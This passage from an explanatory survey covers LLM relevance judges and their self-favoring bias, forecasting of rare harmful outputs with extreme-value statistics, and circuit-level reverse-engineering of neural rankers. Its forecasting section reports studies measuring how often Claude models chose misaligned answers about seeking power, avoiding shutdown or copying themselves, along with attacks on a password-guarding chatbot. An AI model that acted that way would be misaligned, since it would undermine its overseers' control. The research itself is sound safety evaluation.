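Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, all seven rerankers scored above the best human order. Over the 14 rankings, tau was only 0.08, even though the labels' kappa with the human assessors was 0.46, close to UMBRELA's on the same queries. A similar rate of mistakes did little harm when the judge compared ordinary TREC runs, but here the mistakes favored one kind of ranker and so reversed the result.

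The size of the reversal probably overstates the bias. The best human order fits one group of assessors' labels perfectly, including any mistakes, so a second group, which the experiment didn't include, would probably have given it a lower score too.

Meng and colleagues found a similar bias without artificial rankings. They used eight rerankers from three families as judges, and had each one score BM25 and all eight rerankers. The judges tended to give the highest scores to themselves and others in their family. For example, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each ranked itself first and the other second.

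Balog and colleagues tested whether a language-model judge favors text written by AI. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents for 4,000 query-document pairs. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the rewritten versions slightly lower grades, if anything.

### Systems tuned to the judge

Even before the TREC comparison, researchers feared that automatic labels would become circular. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) found a tau of 0.86 between system rankings based on GPT-3.5's labels and those based on human labels, but argued in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* against giving up human assessors. Two of them returned to the question in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024).

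In the 2024 track, Clarke's team had entered a run designed to exploit automatic labels. The team pooled the top results from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and sorted them mainly by GPT-4o's preferences. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under the human assessors' labels. The exploit worked with a prompt that was only similar to UMBRELA's.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if everyone used the judge as a ranker. They re-sorted every run by UMBRELA's labels and then scored it with the same labels. Among the top 60 systems, tau with the human ranking fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs, though with so few systems and only 27 queries, some of this disagreement could be chance. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human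 labels.

The re-sorting also improved the systems' scores with human labels. Tuning a ranker to an automatic judge can therefore produce real gains, but the judge's scores keep rising after those gains stop, so engineers need other evidence to tell when the real improvement has ended.

Clarke and Dietz predicted that automatic and human rankings would agree less as developers built language-model judges into their systems. The 2025 results don't show a collapse in agreement, although many of the best systems used language models. But that year's judge combined several models, and no team was known to have tuned a run to it. Developers can also easily adopt the practice Clarke and Dietz warned about by accident. For example, *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), one team's account of its entry, lists "ensemble judging" among the system's parts.

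### What human spot checks can catch

Thomas and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that tuning a search engine to a language model's labels could make it fit the model's quirks instead of improving relevance. They reported no sign of this at Bing, where the model's labels were closer to searchers' preferences than human labelers' were. Those preferences are the strongest reply to the circularity objection because they come from outside the model, and a ranker that exploits the model's quirks will not necessarily satisfy searchers.

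Bing also has two regular checks. Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of items the model recently labeled, and a team investigates if the rate or pattern of disagreement changes. Large changes are rare, and the investigators side with the model as often as with the assessors. The model also keeps relabeling a fixed set of queries so that engineers notice if its behavior shifts, though this check can't reveal a mistake the model has made from the start.

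The weekly check works well for common mistakes but, like any small sample, will usually miss rare ones. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which estimates the model's confidence in each label and sends the uncertain cases to people. This saves work, but nobody reviews the mistakes the model makes confidently. Balog and colleagues recommend using several different models as judges and having people check a representative sample. Using different models can correct errors specific to one model, but not errors they share. Meng and colleagues cite work by Fröbe, Parry and others (2025), whose title states that language-model assessors agree with one another more than with human assessors. Agreement among three models is weaker evidence for a label than agreement among three independent raters.

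### What more judgments buy

At Bing's prices, labeling results for 300,000 queries with GPT-4 would cost as much as labeling results for 15,000 with typical crowd workers. If the larger sample contained no failures and GPT-4 recognized every failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would drop from 200 per million searches to 10.

The limit depends heavily on which failures the judge misses. If it misses nine in ten failures of some kind, perhaps because the ranker uses a similar model, the limit for that kind is 100 per million, and most of the gain is lost. If it misses all of them, a clean result provides no evidence about them, however many queries the company checks.

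The judge will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of good results, and engineers check one result per query, they get about 3,000 false alarms. At a true failure rate of 10 per million, about three real failures would be mixed in with them. People could review all the flagged results with a fifth of the work of rating 15,000, so the automatic judge makes it practical to search for rare failures, though not to prove that there are none.

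Better models should make fewer mistakes but may not remove the bias. In the DeepMind study, kappa on the 43 queries rose from 0.34 with Gemini 1 Pro to 0.46 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, while tau over the 14 rankings stayed at 0.08. Developers also put better models into their rankers, so the judge and the ranker may remain similar.

An automatic judge can be hard to predict too. Rewording its instructions can change its accuracy in unforeseen ways, and it can be sensitive to the order of documents, as LLM rerankers are. Balog and colleagues also describe tests in which most language models sometimes judged an irrelevant passage relevant after researchers had inserted the query's words at random places in it. A company that relies on such a judge can test many more inputs, but it then can't reliably predict how either the ranker or the judge will respond to the next one.

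## Forecasting rare responses from small tests

If a test only counts failures and finds none, it gives at most an upper limit on the failure rate. It also doesn't distinguish queries that nearly caused a failure from those the model handled easily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures among far more queries than it tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

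### Elicitation probabilities

A language model can give different answers to the same query. The query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer shows a particular behavior, such as giving instructions for making a poison. If the model gives the instructions in one of 1,000 answers and refuses in the rest, the probability is about 0.1%. A test that samples one answer per query would probably miss the behavior.

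Developers can estimate the probability that a model answers a query harmfully by generating many answers to it. They can also pick one harmful sentence and calculate its probability from the model's word probabilities. This takes a single run but leaves out every other wording that gives the same information.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for *n* future queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them.
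- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior if the model answers each query once.

A response that is very unlikely on any single query can still be likely to occur at least once across many queries. If each of a million independent queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

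### Extending a straight line

The method first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher probability always gives a higher score. For example, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37. If *S(ψ)* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, the method assumes that, among the highest scores, its logarithm follows a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

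The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* then gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds, which they convert back into a probability:

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The paper has −*b* in the first formula, a sign error that doesn't follow from its previous line.)

The straight line comes from extreme-value statistics, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of the tail is a straight line. The theorem doesn't show that a language model's scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues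 argued for this by analogy with how models improve during training, and then tested the forecasts.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries on a chatbot. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1% and the tenth riskiest 0.05%, and all ten scores lie on one line. The two scores are −1.527 and −2.028. The shares of queries at or above them are roughly 1/1,001 and 10/1,001, whose logarithms are −6.909 and −4.606. The line through these points has *a* = −4.60 and *b* = −13.93.

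For 100,000 queries, ln *n* is 11.51, so the forecast score is −0.526 and the forecast probability is 18%.

| Number of queries | Probability that one query in that many exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1% |
| 10,000 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 36% |

The same line also gives a behavior frequency: about one query in 24,000 has a probability above 10%.

The line is fitted to only ten queries, so a single query can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest query had a probability of 2% instead of 1%, refitting the line would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 18% to 31%. At 0.5%, the forecast would fall to 12%.

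### Which query will fail?

The company now expects one of the next 100,000 queries to have roughly an 18% chance of a harmful answer, but it doesn't know which one. The calculation doesn't use the text of the queries, so the forecast would be the same whether the ten riskiest queries were about chemistry or cooking.

This is still a prediction about inputs that nobody has run, and it can help a company decide whether to release a model or how closely to monitor it. But it estimates how often or how badly the model will fail across a set of queries, so it doesn't help a shop owner predict what one new wording will do.

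Knowing the probability of a rare response to one query doesn't tell you the probability for a paraphrase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, and found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the riskiest rewording.

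### Tests on Claude models

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

The researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant. They measured how likely the model was to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

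The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, so ordinary queries largely determined its forecasts. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, where 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
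| Harmful information, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which is large, but most of these probabilities were tiny because they referred to one exact sentence, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 and 72% figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. With 900 test queries and 90,000 future ones, 86% were within a factor of ten. The straight-line method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. But the baseline was about as good when the researchers averaged the model's choices over ten questions.

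In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers generated 100 to 500 answers per query with Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecast's average error for the worst query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that future queries would be no worse than the worst one tested. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% later, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

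In these experiments, the later queries outnumbered the test queries by at most about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggested that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 test queries to Google's 14 billion daily searches means extrapolating about seven orders of magnitude, more than twice as far on that plot as they tested.

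### When the test misses a kind of query

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same mix as the test queries and that the model stays the same. Neither is safe to assume for a search engine, because both the system and people's searches keep changing.

Even with the same mix, the test may be too small to include a rare but risky kind of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built such a case with a chatbot guarding a password. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the small test contained none, the line described only the weaker attacks, and the forecast was too low.

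The same thing happened with real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used 44 test prompts to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, typically by a factor of between 5 and 246 at each model's worst set size. This test is harsh because Jones and colleagues always used more than 44 prompts, and the factors come from the least favorable set sizes. Larger models did not have consistently smaller errors.

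Forecasts can also be too high. Some risk scores have an upper limit, and a straight line continues past it.

Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model so that its highest scores would follow the line more closely. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts ruined the models, which replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut a small model's squared forecast error by a factor of about three and left its ordinary answers nearly unchanged. Training rankers to give consistent scores also makes the system easier to predict instead of improving the predictor.

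### Cheaper estimates of rare probabilities

Generating thousands of answers to every test query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely it was under the original model. Suppose 40% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 4,000 times less likely under the original. The original model's probability of giving a harmful answer is then 0.4/4,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities this small from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

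They then used these estimates to forecast the worst-query risk, and the forecasts matched the results well. However, they tested 30% of the reworded questions and forecast the other 70%, a set only 2.3 times as large. Because they split the reworded questions at random, versions of most of the original questions probably appeared in both parts, so this was much easier than forecasting entirely new questions.

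Other work estimates a failure rate rather than forecasting the worst query. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) partly reversed a model's safety training to make failures common enough to count, then extrapolated back to the original model. They estimated rates as low as one in 100,000 using up to about 1,000 labeled answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used only the original model and devoted more of the sampling to partly written answers that seemed likely to end in failure.

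### Extreme values in search

Search researchers have used extreme-value statistics for other purposes. *Surprise* (2020) and *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), for example, use them to decide where to cut off a list of results.

The use closest to forecasting is in image search. In *Web Scale on a Budget*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) predicted how well a system would find matching pictures among 100 million others after indexing only 5 million of them. For each query, they estimated the share *x* of other pictures that score higher than the right one. With *N* other pictures, the right one has an expected rank of 1 + *Nx*. If *x* is one in 20 million, a sample of 5 million will probably contain no picture that scores higher than the right one, but the full collection will contain about five, which puts the right one in about sixth place. When too few pictures in the sample scored higher than the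 right one to estimate *x* reliably, they extrapolated from the highest scores in the sample, much as Jones and colleagues did.

For five models, the predicted average quality was off by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the score from the 5 million pictures as the prediction would have overstated quality by 0.11. This method forecasts how adding documents will affect results for known queries, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how a fixed model will respond to more queries. The method also relies on each picture's score being independent of the others, which isn't true of a listwise reranker.

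### What a test on rankers would need

No published study appears to have used Jones and colleagues' method to forecast a ranker's rare failures.

A test would first need a definition of failure, such as an irrelevant document in first place, and a measure of how close each query comes to it. Many rankers give the same output every time, so the probability of failure for a given input is 0 or 1 and doesn't show how close the query came. The measure could instead be the gap between the scores of the highest-scoring irrelevant document and the highest-scoring relevant one. For an LLM reranker, researchers could shuffle the candidates and count how often an irrelevant document comes first. Ten shuffles would measure this only in steps of 10%, so measuring rare failures would take hundreds or thousands of shuffles per query.

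The labels would have to be unusually accurate. If an automatic judge wrongly marked the best result as irrelevant for 1% of queries, a test of 1,000 would contain about ten false failures. These could fill all ten places that determine the line, and the forecast would reflect the judge's mistakes instead of the ranker's. Checking ten queries by hand is quick, but it wouldn't catch real failures that the judge had missed.

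The test would also need far more queries than usual. In a collection with 43 queries, the ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of the data, which is too large a share to represent a tail. With 100,000 logged queries, researchers could forecast from a random 1,000, compare the result with the other 99,000, and repeat this for many random splits. They should report underestimates and overestimates separately, because missing a real failure is usually worse than raising a false alarm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure with adjustable penalties for each kind of error. Researchers could also forecast a later month's queries to measure the effect of changes in searches and documents.

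Each ranker would need its own test. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) compared retrievers by the 10% of queries on which each did worst. DeepCT, which is built on BM25, shared about three quarters of its worst queries with BM25 on one large collection. But methods that use a language model to add words to queries or documents mostly did worst on different queries than the retrievers they were built on.

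## Reverse-engineering a neural ranker

Benchmarks and forecasts use only a ranker's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out what the parts inside a neural network compute. If they could reduce a ranker to a formula like BM25, people could reliably predict how it would score queries and documents that nobody has tested.

In *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) reverse-engineered a large part of one small cross-encoder, a version of MiniLM trained on web searches. It has about 33 million weights, a tenth as many as the larger version of BERT. They concluded that it computes a variant of BM25 that also counts words with related meanings. Their formula matches the model's scores fairly closely, but some of its inputs come from running the model.

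### Swapping activity between two documents

MiniLM processes the query and the document as one text with a special marker in front. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information between words. For every word, a head gives all the words in the text weights that add up to 1, then adds their information, in those proportions, to that word's vector. The model calculates its relevance score from the marker's final vector, so any evidence that a document is relevant has to end up there.

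An engineer can record all these numbers but can't tell from the recording which ones affect the score. To find out, researchers change some of them and observe the score. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) applied one such method, activation patching, to search. They studied TAS-B, a dense retriever with six layers.

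One of their examples is the query "average snowfall nyc" and a document about snowfall in New York. They made two versions of the document, one with an extra "snowfall" at the end and one with a meaningless filler word, so that both had the same length. They then ran the filler version again but replaced the output of one component, such as a single head, with its output from the "snowfall" version. The effect of the replacement is

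$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{patched score}-\text{filler score}}{\text{"snowfall" score}-\text{filler score}}$$

Suppose the filler version scores 2 and the "snowfall" version scores 5. If replacing one head's output raises the filler version's score to 3.5, the effect is 0.5, meaning that head's output alone recovers half of the difference.

Chen and colleagues found a group of heads in the early layers that detect repeated words and pass that information to later heads. TAS-B processes a document without the query, so these heads can detect that "snowfall" occurs twice but not that the user asked about it. The results come from 100 queries, chosen from about 6,800 because adding or removing a query word changed their scores the most, and may not hold for queries where repetition matters less.

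Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a dense retriever with a cross-encoder in *MechIR*, a software toolkit for such experiments. The dense retriever's response to an added query word was spread thinly over many heads, while several of the cross-encoder's heads responded consistently. This makes the cross-encoder a better candidate for reverse-engineering.

### Path patching

Activation patching can show that a head matters, but not how its information reaches the score, because a change in an early head affects everything after it. Lu and colleagues used path patching, which tests one connection at a time. Take a query containing "Quebec" and the document "Quebec is a small city in Canada." A second version of the document has another "Quebec" at the end. To test whether an early head sends information about the extra word directly to a later head, the researchers run the model four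 times:

1. They run the original document and record the output of every component.
2. They run the document with the extra word and record everything again.
3. They run the original document with the early head's output from run 2. They hold every other component at its value from run 1, except for the later head, which they let the model recompute. Its output can now differ from run 1 only because of what it received directly from the early head.
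4. They run the original document once more, this time with the later head's output from run 3, and measure how much the relevance score changes.

The researchers began at the final score and found the attention heads that affect it directly. They then looked for the heads that send information to those, and continued backwards to the input vectors that represent the words.

They did this with 2,000 random pairs of queries and documents. In one version of the experiment they added a query word, and in the other they added a related word, such as "Toronto" instead of "Quebec". The correlation between the heads' effects in the two versions was 0.99, so the model handles exact and related words with nearly the same heads, though exact matches had larger effects.

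### What the heads compute

The resulting circuit, as researchers call such a set of connected parts, contains 19 of the model's 144 heads.

Thirteen of these are matching heads, spread over the first nine layers. For each query word, they give high weight to the same word in the document and some weight to similar words. The sum of a query word's weights over the document is therefore a soft count of how often that word or a similar one appears. The correlation between a head's weights and the similarity of the words averaged 0.50 for matching heads and 0.13 for the others.

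To check that these matching heads matter, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with averages. The average score fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for documents with an added query word, and from −2.0 to −4.6 for documents with an added related word. The gap between the two kinds of documents shrank from 7.1 to 0.2.

As in BM25, the first mention of a word raises the soft count a lot and further mentions add little. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how document length affects the matching heads. According to the main text, adding irrelevant sentences lowers their attention, but according to an appendix, their attention rises while the relevance score falls. Longer documents do score lower in this test, but the paper doesn't establish which part of the model is responsible.

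In MiniLM, two attention heads in the ninth and tenth layers pass evidence about the rarest query words to the other query words, which BM25 does not do. As a result, how much adding "repair" to a listing raises its MiniLM score may depend on what else the user typed.

The model also needs to know which words are rare. It begins with a table called the embedding matrix, which has one vector for each of 30,522 words and pieces of words. The researchers split this table into simple patterns with a standard method, singular value decomposition:

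$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Each *u* contains one number per word, each *v* is a direction in the space of the vectors, and the *σ* values give the patterns' strengths in descending order. The numbers in the strongest pattern, *u*₁, had a correlation of −0.71 with the words' IDF, so rare words tend to have low values and common words high ones. This makes *u*₁ a rough dictionary of word rarity, which accounts for about half of the variation in IDF.

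Four heads in the eleventh layer then move the evidence from the query words to the marker, with different heads handling rarer and more common words. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, one head's weights had a correlation of 0.88 with the query words' IDF, while another's had a correlation of 0.21 and fell mainly on common words. Together, the four heads compute roughly a sum of soft counts, each multiplied by the word's rarity.

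The next table shows what this changes for the search "bicycle repair". It uses the IDF values from the original example, 4.56 for "bicycle" and 2.99 for "repair", with made-up soft counts.

| Notice | Soft count of "bicycle" | Soft count of "repair" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.78 |
| A, unchanged | 0.70 | 0.05 | 3.34 |
| A plus "maintenance" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4.09 |

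Adding "maintenance" lowered notice A's score under BM25, but here it moves A above B, as most people would want. Giving credit for related words can also be a mistake. "Toronto" is similar to "Quebec" because both are places in Canada, but a page about Toronto is no use to someone planning a trip to Quebec.

### Changing how much a word counts

A correlation with IDF doesn't prove that the model uses the numbers in *u*₁, so Lu and colleagues edited those numbers to test whether it does. For the query "computer science department number", they wrote one document that said "computer computer computer" and another that said "science science science". They then changed the number for "computer" to make the word appear rarer. If the model uses the numbers as they thought, the first document's score should rise more than the second's.

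It did, on average over all their queries. Making the word appear more common had the opposite effect. Larger edits mostly had larger effects, with some small reversals. The researchers had correctly predicted the direction of the change before running the model, though the prediction was modest because it concerned averages over very artificial documents.

As a practical test, they inserted offensive words into ordinary documents, kept the 17,537 cases where this had clearly raised the document's score, and reduced the importance of the inserted word. The version with the offensive word then ranked below the clean version in 80% of cases. With a very large edit, the ranking quality score fell 1.4% to 0.986, so the rest of the ranking hardly changed.

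This edit resembles how Google's engineers adjust the curve of a hand-built signal, but it is less reliable. It failed in about 3,400 cases, and the circuit doesn't show which ones. It also applies to every query, including searches by people who want to know what an offensive word means.

In another small experiment, the researchers adapted the model to a collection about nutrition. They replaced its rarity values with ones that fit the new collection, then trained it further. Over three random seeds, this method gave the best results at the top of the ranking of the four they compared.

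### Testing the formula

Lu and colleagues wrote the whole circuit as a formula:

$$\text{score}\approx c_0+\sum_{i}\left(a_i r_i+b_i M_i+c_i r_i M_i\right),\qquad M_i=\sum_{k=1}^{13}\alpha_k m_{ik}$$

*rᵢ* is the rarity the model assigns to the query's *i*-th word (the word's value in *u*₁ with the sign reversed), and *mᵢₖ* is the word's soft count from matching head *k*. The term *rᵢMᵢ* corresponds to BM25's product of rarity and word count. A regression fits the remaining numbers to bring the formula's results as close as possible to the model's real scores.

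In the main test, the researchers took the top ten BM25 results for queries from 12 public collections, about 278,000 query-document pairs. They fitted the formula separately for each query length on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They compared it with BM25 and with a version of the formula that used random inputs.

| Method | Median correlation with the model's scores | Median rank correlation with the model's order | Mean nDCG@10 |
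|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1 | 1 | 0.510 |
| Formula | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.527 |
| Random inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.350 |

The formula describes the model much better than BM25 does. MiniLM hadn't trained on these collections, so the circuit doesn't exist only because of quirks in its training data. But the researchers refitted the formula's weights on the new collections, so the test doesn't show that weights fitted on one collection would work on another.

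A correlation of 0.84 means that the formula explains 0.84², or about 71%, of the variance in the model's scores, leaving 29% unexplained. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the formula's errors have a standard deviation of √0.29, or 0.54. With errors of that size, the formula can separate a very good match from a very bad one, but it may misorder the top results for a query, which often have similar scores.

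Suppose the errors for two documents are independent and follow a bell curve. The chance that the model really ranks them in the order the formula predicts then depends on the gap between their predicted scores:

| Gap between predicted scores (in standard deviations) | Chance that the predicted order is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | more than 99% |

For two results that are nearly tied, the formula is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

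Even this may be too optimistic, because the 0.84 mixes documents from many queries. Part of it may come from separating queries whose candidates all match well from queries whose candidates all match badly, which doesn't help order the candidates for any one query. The rank correlation is more informative because it compares the order within result lists. A value of 0.76 means that roughly one pair in five is in the wrong order. The mean was lower, at 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the formula reproduced some lists almost perfectly and did badly on others.

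### Good results are not evidence of a good description

Lu and colleagues also point out that the formula reached 88% of the model's nDCG@10. This is very weak evidence that the formula describes the model correctly, because random inputs reached 69% by the same measure and BM25 reached 103%. BM25 ranked the documents slightly better than the neural model did, even though its scores correlated with the model's little more than half as strongly as the formula's did.

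Predicting a ranker requires a description that also reproduces its mistakes. The formula is better than BM25 for predicting what MiniLM will do, although BM25 would search these collections better.

### Why the formula still doesn't predict in advance

The soft counts in the formula come from the attention weights of MiniLM's heads. The last matching heads are in the ninth of the 12 layers, so applying the formula to a new document requires running the first nine layers on it. Running the remaining three is then easier than using the formula, and it gives the exact score.

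A formula that made predictions in advance would have to estimate the soft counts from the words alone, for example from their similarity in meaning. The average correlation between similarity and attention is 0.50, so similarity explains only about a quarter of the variance in a typical matching head's weights. Adding up 13 heads might cancel some of the errors, but Lu and colleagues didn't test such a formula.

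They also didn't test how well the formula predicts the effect of an edit, which is what a shop owner would want to know. It might do better at this than at comparing two different documents. If the formula scores a listing too high because it leaves out something about the topic, it will probably make a similar error on the reworded listing, and the two errors will partly cancel when the owner compares the versions.

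The circuit supports some rough expectations about new inputs. Adding a missing query word should usually help, a rare word should help more than a common one, and a tenth repetition should do almost nothing. Unlike BM25, MiniLM isn't guaranteed to follow these rules. Earlier research that Lu and colleagues cite tested such rules one at a time and found that BERT rankers break most of them. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model combines several rules, so that one can outweigh another. That is plausible, but it would mean that knowing each rule isn't enough to predict the result of an edit that involves several.

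They give three possible reasons for the unexplained part of the scores. The formula is linear but the model isn't. The circuit leaves out some heads and all the feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector between the attention steps. The model may also use facts about the world from its earlier training, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, which a count of similar words wouldn't capture. Google's breakdown of DeepRank into familiar signals may also leave part of that model's scores unexplained.

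### Other cross-encoders work differently

A circuit would be more useful if it applied to other rankers too. Vast and colleagues compared MiniLM with two versions of MonoBERT, a cross-encoder built directly on BERT. MonoBERT-base has 12 layers, like MiniLM, and MonoBERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million weights. They tested the models on web searches, which resemble the models' training data, and on six other collections on subjects such as finance and medicine.

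Their results support parts of the circuit. They used a different method, which estimates each component's importance from how the output changes as an uninformative input is gradually turned into the real one. Eight of MiniLM's ten most important heads were among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues had identified. Ten heads chosen at random would include about one of the 13.

All three models also process the input in similar stages. In the early and middle layers, information passes between the query and document words, first mainly about exact matches and later about related meanings. This evidence then collects in the query words and reaches the marker in the late layers.

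The three models differ in how they turn this evidence into a score. MiniLM processes it within the query and document words, then moves the result to the marker in a few layers. MonoBERT-large moves less processed evidence to the marker and refines it there. MonoBERT-base does some of both. The researchers applied each model's final scoring step to the marker's vector after every layer. Relevant and irrelevant documents received nearly the same scores until about layer 7 in MiniLM and about layer 18 in MonoBERT-large. In MonoBERT-base, which has as many layers as MiniLM, the scores began to separate around layer 3. This is only a rough measure, because the scoring step is trained for the last layer.

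None of this shows up in the usual quality scores. On a standard web search test from 2019, nDCG@10 was 0.74 for MiniLM, 0.73 for MonoBERT-base and 0.71 for MonoBERT-large.

Most surprisingly, unlike the MonoBERT models, MiniLM seems to rely on evidence of irrelevance. Some of its heads are more active when the document doesn't fit the query. In one experiment, the researchers blocked all attention except the marker's attention to itself, then gradually increased the weight of that attention. MiniLM's relevance estimate rose almost steadily, with a correlation of 0.92, while neither MonoBERT model showed such a steady rise.

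This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the experiment used only one query and one unrelated document. The researchers also acknowledge that their way of blocking attention lets some information through, because the model calculates the remaining weight before the other words are removed.

The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the BM25-like circuit. A model that adds a point for every match will rank documents in the same order as one that subtracts a point for every missing match. The two could differ on unusual inputs, such as a nearly empty page that contains neither matches nor clear signs of a different topic. Someone relying on the wrong description might predict ordinary results well but make poor predictions for these inputs.

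The models' behavior also depends on the subject. MiniLM relied on much the same components in every collection, but the most important components in both MonoBERT models changed from one unfamiliar collection to another. A circuit found in MonoBERT with web searches might therefore poorly describe how it handles medical questions. On unfamiliar subjects, all three models relied more on exact matches, which makes it easier for documents that repeat the query's words without answering it to rank too high.

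Larger models may also have several routes for the same information. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of MonoBERT, blocked one type of connection at a time. Stopping the query words from receiving information directly from the document lowered nDCG@10 only from 0.81 to 0.80. Stopping them from receiving information from anywhere, including each other, lowered it to 0.66. A researcher who tested only the direct connection could wrongly conclude that the information it carries doesn't matter.

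### What researchers know about LLM rerankers

Researchers have also begun to study rerankers with billions of weights, mostly with methods that give less detailed answers. One is probing, in which researchers train a small, simple model to estimate a quantity from the larger model's internal activity. If the small model succeeds, the activity must contain information about that quantity.

*Probing Ranking LLMs* (2024) applied this to four rerankers with about 7 to 13 billion weights. The models' activity contained clear information about how many of the query's words a document includes, what share of the query those words make up, and how often they occur relative to the document's length. The probes did not detect the BM25 score. The results were broadly the same for all four models.

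The probe results don't rule out that large rerankers compute something like BM25. The probes tested for the standard BM25 score, but the variant in MiniLM also counts related words, and MiniLM's scores have a correlation of only 0.46 with BM25. The same probes might have missed the circuit in MiniLM too. Even a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it for ranking.

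Patching can show whether a model uses information, and *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) applied activation patching to large language models that judge or rank documents. Path patching is harder to extend because it takes so much computation. Testing each of MiniLM's 144 heads on 2,000 pairs takes at least 288,000 runs for the first step backwards from the score. The 4-billion-weight reranker that Yan and colleagues built has 1,152 heads, so the same step would take 2.3 million runs. Each run would also use a model about 120 times as large, so the step would take roughly 1,000 times as much computation. Vast and colleagues avoided patching because of the computation required, even though their largest model had only 340 million weights, and they left LLM rerankers out of their study.

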